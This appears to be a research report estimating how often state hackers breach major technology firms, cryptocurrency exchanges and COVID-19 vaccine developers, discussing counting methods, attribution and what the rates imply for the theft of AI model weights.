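The levels are the lowest the evidence supports. For example, Microsoft believes the 2021 hackers gained access to sensitive authentication data, which some analysts would count as reaching a prized asset.

| Level of success | Intrusions | Minimum yearly rate over 100 firm-years |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold or more | 5 | 5% |
| Asset reached or taken | 2 | 2% |
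| Asset taken | 1 | 1% |

A complete search could change these figures greatly. If it found one more foothold at each of nine of the other 18 firms, the first rate would rise from 5% to 14%. One more theft would double the last rate. Even after a complete search, the statistical uncertainty would be large with so few thefts.

The count in the first row could also be too high by one. Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion was probably connected to the one in 2023, though the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had produced no specific evidence for this. If Microsoft is right, the two Storm-0558 rows may be stages of the same intrusion, which would make the foothold rate 4%.

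### Famous cases outside the count

Several of the best-known intrusions show how deep into a firm state hackers can get, but they don't belong in the table. They can't be counted in the numerator because the denominator doesn't cover their firms or dates.

In Operation Aurora, hackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies, including Yahoo, Adobe and Morgan Stanley. Google announced in January 2010 that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. According to a summary that the Cyber Safety Review Board cites, Google was the only victim that confirmed the attack and publicly blamed China. Google's parent is in the cohort, but the intrusion happened a decade too early to count.

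In 2011, hackers stole secret keys from the security company RSA. Its SecurID tokens used those keys to generate login codes for tens of millions of people. In 2020, hackers stole the tools that FireEye, another security company, used to simulate attacks on its clients. TechRadar's *Trellix confirms data breach after hack* describes the thieves as most likely state-sponsored and notes that investigators later linked the theft to the SolarWinds operation.

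F5, the clearest recent case, discovered its intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October, 67 days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). A letter to the company from US Senator Cassidy dates the hackers' access to as early as 2023. If that is right, the dwell time was between 19 and 31 months. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the intrusion has since been linked to a China-based espionage group.

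| Firm | Discovered or disclosed | Level of success | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January 2010 | Asset taken | In the cohort, but before April 2020 |
| RSA | 2011 | Asset taken | Not in the cohort |
| SolarWinds | 2020 | Asset reached | Not in the cohort |
| FireEye | 2020 | Asset taken | Not in the cohort |
| F5 | August 2025 | Asset taken | Not in the cohort |

SolarWinds doesn't fit the three levels well because they describe theft, and the hackers wanted to put something into its update system. "Asset reached" is the nearest match. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which also often come up in discussions of state hacking, aren't in the cohort either.

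The 2026 cases are harder to use because the attacker or the victim is unclear. Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*, reported in October that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code and employee information from Meta. The case would matter in a longer study because Meta is in the cohort. But criminals also steal code and credentials, so it shouldn't count as a state intrusion without evidence that a state was responsible.

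The security company Trellix confirmed unauthorized access to part of its source code in 2026 but did not say who was responsible or how long they had access, according to The Hacker News' *Trellix Confirms Source Code Breach With Unauthorized Repository Access* (2026). The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026) reports that the group, usually linked to North Korea, entered an Indian IT services company through an engineer's laptop. The article does not name the company, so an analyst cannot check it against a list of firms.

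### How famous breaches inflate the rate

An analyst who skips the cohort might start with the firms that come to mind, such as Google, RSA, SolarWinds, FireEye, Microsoft and F5. These six account for 98 firm-years from 2009 to 2025, counting FireEye only through 2021 because it then disappeared in a merger. The cases above include nine footholds or deeper intrusions at these firms, five of which ended in the theft of an asset.

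| | Six famous firms, 2009–2025 | Cohort of 20, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-years | 98 | 100 |
| Share of firms with at least one intrusion | 100% | At least 10% |
| Yearly rate, foothold or more | 9.2% | At least 5% |
| Yearly rate, asset taken | 5.1% | At least 1% |

The famous firms' theft rate is about five times the cohort's minimum. A complete search of the cohort might close some of that gap, but the 100% in the first column doesn't measure risk, because the list includes only firms that suffered an intrusion. It excludes Apple and Texas Instruments, which would have lowered the average.

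The choice of years also inflates the rate, because the period starts in the year of Aurora and ends in the year the F5 theft was discovered. Using 2012–2024 for the same firms excludes the thefts from Google, RSA and F5. That leaves two thefts in 75 firm-years and nearly halves the rate, to 2.7%.

The estimated rate can also depend on the cohort's starting date. PwC counted 11 technology companies in the top 100 at the end of March 2009, and Google was large enough to be one of them. A study that began then would have recorded the theft from Google within its first year, giving a rate of at least 9%, while one that began a year later would have missed it. Fixing the date in advance stops an analyst from choosing the one that gives the more striking result, although the result still depends partly on luck.

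### The same firms and the same hackers

Microsoft had four of the cohort's five intrusions, in five firm-years. The other 19 firms had one known intrusion in 95 firm-years, so the average rate of 5% does not describe either Microsoft or the rest of the cohort.

If every firm faced a foothold rate of 5% a year, the chance of at least one in five years would be 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%. Between four and five of the 20 firms should then have had an intrusion, but the table shows only two. The gap could reflect unsearched records, but it could also arise if states keep returning to the same company. An estimate of how many firms will suffer an intrusion has to allow for repeat targeting, since five intrusions at one firm produce the same average rate as one intrusion at each of five firms.

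States have good reasons to return to Microsoft. Its products hold other organisations' secrets, and what hackers learn in one intrusion may help with the next. Storm-0558 was looking for information about identity systems when it entered the corporate network in 2021. Large firms also inherit intruders when they buy other companies. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, a small networking company outside the cohort, when Microsoft bought it in April 2020. The device became a foothold at Microsoft when the company gave the engineer access to its own network.

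Mergers can also hide repeat victims. FireEye and McAfee Enterprise merged to form Trellix, so an analyst who searches by company name will find one breach at FireEye and another at Trellix. A sensible rule is to assign each intrusion to the company that owned the network at the time and note any predecessor.

Some attackers also appear more than once. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and the RSA theft. If they are the same group, it broke into Google in 2009, RSA in 2011 and Microsoft in 2023. Midnight Blizzard accounts for three of the five rows in the cohort table, counting its SolarWinds victims separately, and Storm-0558 accounts for the other two. The whole observed rate therefore comes from two groups, and it could change sharply if either received new orders or lost its best people.

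### One supplier, many victims

The SolarWinds operation produced two of the five footholds, at Microsoft and Cisco. These were not independent events, because both firms installed the same update from the same supplier. If the attackers had chosen ten of the 20 firms for further intrusion, the foothold count would have been 13 instead of 5, with no additional campaign. Half of the cohort would have had an intrusion in the first year, and anyone who treated the ten as independent would have been far too confident about the rate for the next year.

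The cohort has five victim entries but only three or four campaigns, depending on whether the two Storm-0558 rows belong to the same campaign. An analyst should therefore record victims and campaigns in separate columns.

A firm's position in the supply chain also affects how an intrusion should be counted. The 2023 email intrusion compromised email accounts at 22 organisations, at least three of them private companies, and the State Department alone lost about 60,000 emails. Only Microsoft lost the signing key. The intrusion therefore counts as one theft of a signing key, but as 22 cases in an estimate of how often organisations have their email read.

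A theft from a supplier can also create risks that no count has yet recorded. About 85% of the Fortune 500 (roughly 425 firms) use F5's products, according to the letter from Cassidy. The hackers took details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed, which could help them break into some of those firms later. Lowenstein Sandler reports that independent reviewers found no evidence of tampering with F5's source code or its system for releasing software, so the case differs from SolarWinds. Using the stolen flaws would take a further intrusion at each customer, so an analyst should add those firms to the count only if such intrusions happen.

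### What an official review adds

Companies often have to explain an intrusion before they fully understand it. In September 2023 Microsoft said that Storm-0558 had most likely obtained the signing key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its software fails. Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key, and in November it told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate. It corrected the public version in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Until then, an analyst who relied on Microsoft's statement would have had the wrong cause and probably the wrong date for the theft.

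The review also changed smaller details that affect a count. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had accessed its data on 21 June 2023, but logs later showed access on 6 June. In Britain, Microsoft initially reported three affected accounts and then found more victims. The review describes the 2021 intrusion, including its dates and its origin in a company Microsoft had bought, in enough detail to enter it as a separate row. It also records uncertainties that companies have little reason to dwell on in their own statements. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about the key without settling on one, and the hackers may have taken other keys as well.

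Official reviews still depend on the victim for evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed 20 organisations and had help from American intelligence and police agencies, but much of what it knew about Microsoft's network came from Microsoft, and some logs no longer existed. Its harsher conclusions, such as that the intrusion was preventable, are judgements about Microsoft's security and don't help estimate how often intrusions happen.

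There are also too few reviews to fill a cohort table. The Microsoft review was the board's third since its creation in 2022, and the board chose the case because of who the victims were. Most of the other 19 firms have never had an outside panel reconstruct an intrusion month by month. Part of Microsoft's lead in the table may therefore come from better documentation of its intrusions. A firm whose intrusions are documented only in its own press releases will look safer than one that investigators have examined, even if states have broken into both equally often.

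## North Korean theft from cryptocurrency firms

A cryptocurrency exchange, which holds and trades digital coins for its customers, can hardly miss or hide a large theft. Coin transfers appear on a blockchain, a public ledger, so outsiders can see the money leave. Microsoft, by contrast, learned that hackers had stolen its signing key only because a customer noticed.

On 29 October 2026 hackers robbed Binance, which ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) calls the world's largest exchange. The first coins left at about 4:20 p.m. New York time, and other companies had begun freezing some of them by 5:14 p.m., according to *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) by Chainalysis, a firm that traces stolen coins. Within a day, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, another tracing firm, blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. The FBI named the same group on 31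 October, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies involvement. By comparison, the Chinese groups in the American indictments faced charges a median of 10 years after their first break-in.

This record is close to complete only for the highest level of success, "asset taken". *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's own account of the attack. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install an AI coding tool, and Binance replaced the device. By September the hackers had compromised another engineer's device through a fake job interview. By 20 October they had begun to spread to two more devices, and nine days later they took $6.34 billion. If they had given up on 28 October, the public might never have heard about the foothold.

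Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If those and the theft were the only attempts, 1 in 58 (1.7%) succeeded, but Binance still lost its coins that year.

### The yearly totals

In the table, Chainalysis's sum for 2022 comes from Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*, its figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Security MEA's *North Korean Attackers Stole 61% Of Stolen Cryptocurrencies In 2024*, and its sum for 2025 comes from The Record. The 2026 sum comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The last two columns show North Korea's share of the value of all stolen cryptocurrency. TRM's figures for that share from 2022 to 2025 come from crypto.news.

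| Year | Sum attributed to North Korea | Incidents (Chainalysis) | Share, Chainalysis | Share, TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.65 billion | No figure | 45% | 22% |
| 2023 | $661 million | 20 | 37% | 37% |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | 47 | 61% | 39% |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | About 12 (implied) | 59% | 64% |
| 2026, to late October | $7.4 billion | About 40 (implied) | 89% | 85% |

Chainalysis's shares for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from the worldwide totals of $3.7 billion and $1.8 billion in finews.asia's *Chainalysis*. PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* quotes Chainalysis's statement that North Korea broke its record with 74% fewer known attacks. If the comparison is with the 47 attacks of 2024, there were about 12 in 2025. For 2026, The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) gives Chainalysis's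 average loss per attack as $185.65 million. Dividing $7.4 billion by that average gives about 40 attacks, assuming Chainalysis's total is close to TRM's.

Two estimates of North Korea's long-run cryptocurrency thefts are fairly consistent. CoinChapter's *North Korean Hackers Stole $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024, Chainalysis Reveals* cites a United Nations figure of $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025) gives Chainalysis's all-time total as $6.75 billion at the end of 2025, and subtracting the thefts from 2024 and 2025 leaves about $3.4 billion. Greig reports that investigators from the UN and several countries blame North Korea for stealing billions since 2017. The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea lost its mandate in 2024 after a Russian veto, and 11 countries then formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue its work.

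### Where the trackers disagree

Trackers agree much more closely on how much North Korea stole than on how many thefts it carried out. For 2025, the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives a total of $2.06 billion, within 2% of Chainalysis's figure, but it counts 79 incidents, while Chainalysis's statement implies about 12. Elliptic, a third tracing firm, had linked the Bybit hack and more than thirty others to North Korea by early October that year, according to Help Net Security. A few large thefts make up most of the money, and every tracker finds those. But a base rate depends on the number of thefts, and the highest count is more than six times the lowest.

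Much of the gap probably comes from small cases. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says mainstream reporting leaves out hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, company founders and small projects. Chainalysis's 2024 data do include some attacks that brought in as little as $10,000, according to Security Boulevard's *North Korean Hackers Stole $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024* (2024). A rate for firms should exclude thefts from individuals, which would bring the counts closer together.

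Trackers also disagree about who was responsible. Chainalysis attributed 61% of the value stolen in 2024 to North Korea, while TRM attributed only 39%. If both started from Chainalysis's worldwide total of $2.2 billion, the gap would be about $480 million. The two largest thefts that finews.asia names for that year, from DMM Bitcoin in Japan and WazirX in India, totaled $540 million, so a disagreement over one or two cases could explain most of the gap. Outsiders can't easily check, because Chainalysis declined to tell The Record which smaller incidents it had attributed to North Korea in 2025.

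A blockchain records where stolen coins go but not who stole them. Elliptic and TRM connected a September 2026 theft from the exchange Bitget to North Korea partly by linking the funds to wallets from earlier thefts, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole Over $350 Million*. An error in an early attribution could therefore cause errors in later ones. The Liquid Network lost $320 million to theft the same month, and Tom's Hardware's *North Korea named as primary suspect in $387 million Bitget crypto hack* does not identify a culprit for that theft.

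Estimates also differ in what they count. TRM counts only hacks and leaves out phishing, fraud and the earnings of North Korean IT workers, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026*. These differences matter more than disputes over the value of a single theft. Bitget, for example, raised its loss estimate from $351.6 million to $387.5 million because the first figure had missed coins on two networks, according to Gândul's *Jaf de 387,5 milioane de dolari în criptomonede la Bitget*.

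### Bybit and the weight of a single theft

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft until Binance. They first compromised a supplier, Safe, whose wallet software Bybit used to approve transfers. Safe said after a forensic review that the hackers had taken over one of its developers' machines. They used that access to disguise a malicious transfer, which Bybit's staff then approved. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor. In the terms used for technology firms, the hackers gained a foothold at Safe and took the asset from Bybit, so a count should record one theft, at Bybit.

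This one theft supplied about three-quarters of North Korea's total for the year.

| Year | Largest theft | Amount | Share of North Korea's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ronin Network | About $0.5 billion | About a third |
| 2024 | DMM Bitcoin | $305 million | 23% |
| 2025 | Bybit | $1.5 billion | 74% |
| 2026, to late October | Binance | $6.36 billion | 86% |

TRM Labs puts the five largest thefts at $9.1 billion in total, and the Ronin amount is that total minus the other four. The remaining 95 incidents that TRM has attributed to North Korea since 2017 brought in $3.7 billion, an average of $39 million each. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases dominate the total.

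A few large thefts make up most of the total, so a single theft can reverse a trend. According to TRM, North Korea stole $643 million in the first half of 2026, down 62% from about $1.7 billion a year earlier, and two thefts in April accounted for 90% of the $643 million. Yet by the end of October, 2026 had become the worst year on record.

One very large theft can also distort the average loss per attack. The Korea Times reports that this average nearly quadrupled between 2021 and 2026, from $50.65 million to $185.65 million. If there were about 40 attacks in 2026, those other than Binance averaged about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure. The typical attack may therefore have become smaller even as the average rose.

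### A yearly rate for exchanges

One possible reference class is every centralised exchange (one run by a company that holds its customers' coins) with at least $100 million in customer assets. In the 34 months from January 2024 to October 2026, trackers or officials linked North Korea to thefts from at least six such exchanges: DMM Bitcoin, WazirX, Bybit, Upbit, Bitget and Binance. Upbit lost only $30 million, but it is South Korea's largest exchange and holds well over $100 million in customer assets.

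The count leaves out Drift and KelpDAO, the victims of the two April thefts, because they are decentralised finance platforms, which run largely on automated software and would need a separate denominator. The count also leaves out Rain, a smaller exchange on Finance.ua's list of victims, because its size is uncertain.

There is no authoritative count of exchanges above $100 million, so the table uses three possible counts. The last row covers only the ten largest exchanges, assumed to include Binance, Bybit and Bitget.

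| Reference class | Firm-years | Thefts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 exchanges | 142 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 100 exchanges | 283 | 6 | 2.1% |
| 200 exchanges | 567 | 6 | 1.1% |
| The ten largest | 28 | 3 | 10.6% |

If there are 100 exchanges, the average exchange has about a 10% chance of at least one theft in five years, and one of the ten largest has about a 41% chance. The other 90 exchanges had three thefts in 255 firm-years, or 1.2% a year, so the rate for the largest firms was about nine times as high. Hackers who need months to break in have good reason to choose a firm with billions, and Chainalysis told The Record that North Korea had concentrated on large, centralised targets in 2025.

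The rate for the whole class hardly depends on when the count stops. Ending in December 2025 would leave four thefts in 200 firm-years, or 2%. The rate for the ten largest firms is much less stable. At the end of August 2026 it was 3.8%, when the Bybit theft was the only one, and then two thefts within five weeks nearly tripled it. Stopping the count just after the Binance theft also inflates this rate, as the choice of years did for the six famous technology firms.

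These rates are minimums for North Korea alone. Chainalysis attributed 47 incidents in 2024 to North Korea, and only two of them are among the six thefts above. Some of the other 45 may have hit exchanges large enough to count, although many probably hit individuals or small projects.

### Coins and model weights

Model weights resemble an exchange's coins as targets for theft. Both are digital, a few firms hold the most valuable ones, and a thief can move them across borders electronically. An exchange can keep some coins offline in cold wallets, which Bitget said the thieves didn't touch, but it needs others online to pay withdrawals. Similarly, an AI developer that sells access to its model has to keep the weights on machines that serve customers.

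Hackers could also break into AI developers in a similar way. They reached Binance's coins through engineers who installed developer tools and went to job interviews, as engineers at AI developers do. Binance's security team had already stopped dozens of North Korean attempts. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, North Korean operatives pose as investors to probe companies' systems, and their IT worker schemes focus on AI as well as blockchain companies.

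Stealing cryptocurrency differs from stealing model weights. Bitget's attackers made fraudulent withdrawals look legitimate, according to *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026), and never took the private keys, the secret codes that control its coins. A transfer worth billions takes only a small message, whereas a set of weights runs to terabytes and is easier to catch on its way out. In this respect, theft rates at exchanges may overstate the risk to weights.

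Coins are also far more useful to North Korea than model weights. A thief can start exchanging coins within minutes, and the Binance haul equalled 22% of the country's 2025 gross domestic product, according to The Korea Times. To benefit from stolen weights, North Korea would need expensive computers and people who know how to run them, or a buyer who has both. Its record against exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how often it would try to steal weights. A state with large data centres might want weights much more, but it has had less reason to rob exchanges, so these figures are of little use for estimating its success rate.

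However, thefts of model weights are harder to notice than thefts of coins. Stolen coins disappear from the owner's account, but a thief can copy weights without removing the original or disrupting the developer's product. If only one in five thefts from the ten largest exchanges had become public, their recorded rate would have been about 2% instead of 10.6%, with no change in the true risk. An absence of known weight thefts is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than an absence of known coin thefts would be.

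Exchanges can also limit the damage after a theft. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the hackers took, and Binance replaced about 95% of the stolen assets with its own money within days. An AI developer whose weights were stolen would still have its own copy, but it could not freeze the thief's, and the thief could keep running the model for as long as its value justified the cost of electricity.

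## State hacking of COVID-19 vaccine research

The COVID-19 pandemic comes close to a natural experiment on how quickly states react when an asset suddenly becomes more valuable. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts don't show this, because it has wanted cryptocurrency for years. At the start of January 2020, few people outside the field cared about coronavirus vaccine research, but within weeks almost every government wanted a vaccine. Neither the hackers nor the research firms had planned the change. If states put more effort into stealing more valuable things, attacks on this research should have risen soon afterwards.

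### The first weeks

The earliest dated evidence comes from the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, two hackers in China. Prosecutors say they worked partly for their own profit and partly with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The indictment alleges that on 25 and 27 January 2020, Li searched for weaknesses at a Maryland biotechnology firm that had announced its vaccine research less than a week earlier. It alleges that he also examined the network of a Massachusetts firm known to be working on a vaccine on 27 January, and moved on to a California firm on 1 February, one day after that firm announced research on antiviral drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until 30 January.

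In another case, prosecutors say an intelligence officer directed the hacking. According to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, the contractor Xu Zewei told an officer in the MSS's Shanghai bureau on about 19 February that he had broken into a research university in southern Texas. Three days later the officer told him to target the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19. Xu later reported that he had their contents. Italy extradited Xu in April 2026. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large, and in October the United States was offering up to $10 million for information about him, according to IBTimes UK's *US Seeks Chinese Hacker Zhang Yu Under $10M Reward Programme* (2026).

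These dates are good evidence that hackers can change targets within days. But a first look at a company's network takes little effort, so a fast one doesn't mean that a state can redirect a large operation just as fast. Li and Dong had also reacted quickly before the pandemic, for example by targeting a pastor in Chengdu days after the provincial government banned his church.

The hackers also continued their other work. Prosecutors describe activity against 14 organisations and online services in the first half of 2020, and only four were firms working on COVID-19 vaccines, drugs or tests. The other ten included an Australian solar company, whose network Li entered the day after his last search at the Maryland firm, and a Spanish electronics and defence company that lost about 900 gigabytes of documents.

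The hackers got into at least four of those ten, while prosecutors allege no break-in at any of the COVID-19 firms. The numbers are too small to tell whether the COVID-19 firms were better defended. If each of the four COVID-19 firms had faced a 40% chance of a break-in, all four would have escaped about 13% of the time. Prosecutors also had good reason to include the break-ins they could prove, which makes break-ins look more common among the other ten.

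### From warnings to confirmed thefts

On 16 July 2020, British, Canadian and American agencies issued a joint advisory about APT29, the Russian group also behind the SolarWinds operation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2020) reported that the group had used custom malware against organisations around the world, including some developing vaccines. The NSA said the vaccine targets were in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to the news report *Coronavirus*, the advisory dated the activity to "throughout 2020" but referred only to "various organisations", so it doesn't give the number of targets.

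Official accounts also leave it unclear whether APT29 succeeded. In the UK government's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020), ministers accused Russia of "collecting information" on vaccine development, which could mean that its hackers had taken some. But officials suggested that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. Chemistry World reported that a Kremlin spokesman denied any Russian involvement.

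The charges against Li and Dong became public on 21 July. Gallagher and Riley (2020), in *Two college friends-turned-prolific hackers allegedly tried to steal COVID vaccine data*, reported that it was unclear whether the two had entered the COVID-19 firms or obtained any data. The phrase "tried to steal" goes further than the specific allegations, which are that the two searched for weaknesses. The victims' names are also uncertain. FDAnews' *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* mentioned Moderna next to the unnamed Massachusetts firm, but that doesn't confirm that Moderna was the target. The case is therefore best recorded as a search for weaknesses at an unnamed vaccine developer.

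On 13 November, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) reported that three more groups had targeted seven prominent companies. One group was Russian (Strontium, Microsoft's name at the time for APT28) and two were North Korean (Zinc and Cerium). According to ITPro's *State-backed hackers are disrupting COVID-19 vaccine efforts*, one of the seven companies was a clinical research organisation and another had developed a virus test, which apparently leaves five vaccine makers. ITPro took Microsoft's account to mean that a handful of the attacks had succeeded, though the hackers may have gained only footholds.

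In December the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had accessed documents about their vaccine. The agency did not name an attacker at the time, so a count of state intrusions should include this case only with separate evidence that a state was responsible.

| Attacker | Activity | Made public | Targets | Deepest level reported |
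|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Dong (China) | January to May 2020 | July 2020 | Two vaccine developers, one antiviral developer, one maker of tests | Search for weaknesses |
| Xu and Zhang (China) | From February 2020 | July 2025 | Universities and individual researchers | Contents of researchers' mailboxes taken |
| APT29 (Russia) | Throughout 2020 | July 2020 | Vaccine organisations in three countries | Unclear |
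| Strontium (Russia), Zinc and Cerium (North Korea) | Months before November 2020 | November 2020 | Seven companies | Some successes, depth unclear |
| Not named | Unclear | December 2020 | European Medicines Agency | Vaccine documents accessed |

The two clearest losses in the table happened at a university and a regulator, so neither would appear in a count of intrusions at vaccine companies. Similarly, in early 2019, before the pandemic, Li and Dong stole research belonging to two American drug companies, and prosecutors say they took it from a testing company that worked for both. An analyst who wants to know how often states obtain a firm's research therefore also has to search the records of its partners.

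### How many developers were attacked?

The WHO's running list of vaccine candidates is a natural denominator because it also includes developers with no known attacks. By late 2020 it had dozens of candidates in human trials and well over a hundred at earlier stages.

The numerator is harder to establish. Microsoft's account mentions five vaccine makers and the indictment mentions two. Neither source names them, and the two could be among Microsoft's five, so the total is between five and seven. APT29's targets would add an unknown number. The table shows the rates that five to seven would give for three illustrative class sizes.

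| Developers in the class | Share with a reported attempt |
|---|---|
| The 10 closest to approval, if they include every known target | 50% to 70% |
| 50 with a vaccine in human trials | 10% to 14% |
| 200 on the whole list | 2.5% to 3.5% |

The first row is plausible, since Microsoft called its seven companies prominent and hackers had good reason to target the leaders. The share with a confirmed breach is much less certain, because none of these sources names a vaccine developer whose own network state hackers broke into. If Microsoft's "handful" meant break-ins at three of the five vaccine makers, the share would be 6% of a class of 50, but it could also be zero.

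The WHO's list counted vaccine candidates, so an analyst would need to count the developers separately, since one developer could have several candidates and two partners could share one. The list also included Chinese and Russian developers, which their own governments had little need to hack. The analyst should use the list as it stood on an early date, such as the end of March 2020, because choosing firms that later succeeded would favour those that had become attractive targets.

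### More attacks or more searching

The simplest way to use the episode is to compare recorded attacks on vaccine research before and after January 2020. But defenders also started looking harder, and better detection can raise the count, as it can in vendors' data.

There is good evidence that defenders looked harder. In May 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned that Chinese hackers were targeting vaccine research, and an NCSC director called protecting health research organisations a top priority, according to the Washington Examiner's *UK says Russian hackers attacked COVID-19 vaccine research firms*. Attribution also changed, as the NCSC said no one had publicly linked two of APT29's malware tools to the group before the July advisory. Counts of Russian activity before 2020 might omit earlier attacks with the same tools, which would make the later rise look steeper.

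The speed of disclosure also suggests that vaccine cases received special attention. Li's searches at vaccine firms became public in under six months, while a theft from a Californian defence firm in the same indictment began in December 2014, more than five years before the charges. But other vaccine-related cases took just as long. Prosecutors indicted Xu and Zhang in 2023 (Government Technology) and made the charges public in July 2025 (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*), so an analyst working at the end of 2020 would have missed the best-documented theft of COVID-19 research in the table.

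Extra attention to one sector doesn't necessarily help other sectors. In July 2020, three governments publicly warned about APT29's attacks on vaccine research. At the time, the same group was using SolarWinds' software to enter other organisations, and nobody discovered that operation until December.

A control group could help separate the two effects. The obvious choice is other drug research, such as work on cancer, whose value did not jump in early 2020. Here is how it would work with invented numbers:

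| | Recorded attacks, 2019 | Recorded attacks, 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine research | 4 | 24 | Sixfold |
| Cancer drug research | 10 | 20 | Twofold |

If states attacked cancer research equally often in both years, the doubling in the second row must come from better detection. Dividing six by two then gives a true threefold increase in attacks on vaccine research. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences.

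The calculation makes two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that detection improved equally for both kinds of research. Governments concentrated their help on vaccine developers, so a company that worked only on cancer drugs would be a poor control. Cancer projects at the vaccine makers themselves would be better, because the same security team probably monitored both kinds of research. The second assumption is that hackers did not shift their attacks from cancer research to vaccine research. If they cut their attacks on cancer research by a third, a doubling of recorded attacks on it would mean that detection had tripled, and attacks on vaccine research would only have doubled.

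None of the official warnings described here makes such a comparison. The closest substitute is the record of Li and Dong, because investigators seem to have reconstructed much of it from the hackers' own activity. It includes steps a victim would be unlikely to notice, such as looking up a company on a consulting firm's website. If investigators were following the hackers, extra monitoring at vaccine firms would have had much less effect on what they found. Demers said in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference* that private companies had not been tracking the pair as an organised threat. Vendors' figures would therefore probably not have shown the change.

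This record is evidence that the pair shifted partly towards COVID-19. They were already stealing drug research in early 2019, when they took 2 gigabytes from one company and 105 gigabytes from another. In 2020 they searched for weaknesses at four COVID-19 firms, but they also entered the network of a British company that uses AI in cancer research and examined the network of an American cancer biotechnology firm. However, prosecutors chose which events to include, and an attack on vaccine research was an obvious choice in July 2020.

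### Several states at once

By November 2020, at least six hacking teams from three countries had allegedly targeted COVID-19 research, counting Li and Dong as one team and Xu and Zhang as another. The pandemic gave all of them the same reason to act. A firm whose research suddenly becomes valuable can therefore face several new attackers in the same year, even if no state had shown interest in it before.

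A long-run average can hide a year of unusually high risk. If a firm's yearly risk of theft is 1% in four years out of five and 6% in the other, the yearly rates add up to 10%, so the chance of at least one theft over the five years is 1 − exp(−0.10), or 9.5%. An analyst who assumed a 1% risk every year would have estimated 4.9%.

The vaccine cases are much less useful for estimating how often an attack on a well-defended firm succeeds. At the Texas university, hackers stole researchers' email, which is usually easier to reach than data kept on isolated machines. Li and Dong usually got in through publicly known software flaws, so if they tried and failed to enter a firm, that would be little evidence that it could keep out a better-equipped team. APT29 was better equipped, but the governments that exposed it did not publish how many vaccine developers it attacked or how many it entered.

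## Telling state intrusions from criminal ones

A break-in can be counted as a state intrusion only after attribution, the work of identifying who was responsible. The break-in at the European Medicines Agency has no named attacker, so it can't be counted. The evidence on technology firms and cryptocurrency exchanges also depends on attribution, and mistakes can wrongly add cases to the count or leave them out.

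### How investigators identify an attacker

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, American government investigators first examine the attackers' techniques and malware, then look for the infrastructure behind the attack, such as the servers that sent commands to the malware. They also ask who would have wanted to attack this victim. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) adds evidence from informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics. Security companies rarely have informants or intercepts, so a government can sometimes name an attacker when the victim can't.

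*Six Signals for Threat Attribution* describes three levels of attribution, taken from work by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan. Tactical attribution covers the technical side of an incident, operational attribution identifies the campaign and the group running it, and strategic attribution identifies who is ultimately responsible. Counting state intrusions requires strategic attribution, but a malware match on its own is only tactical evidence.

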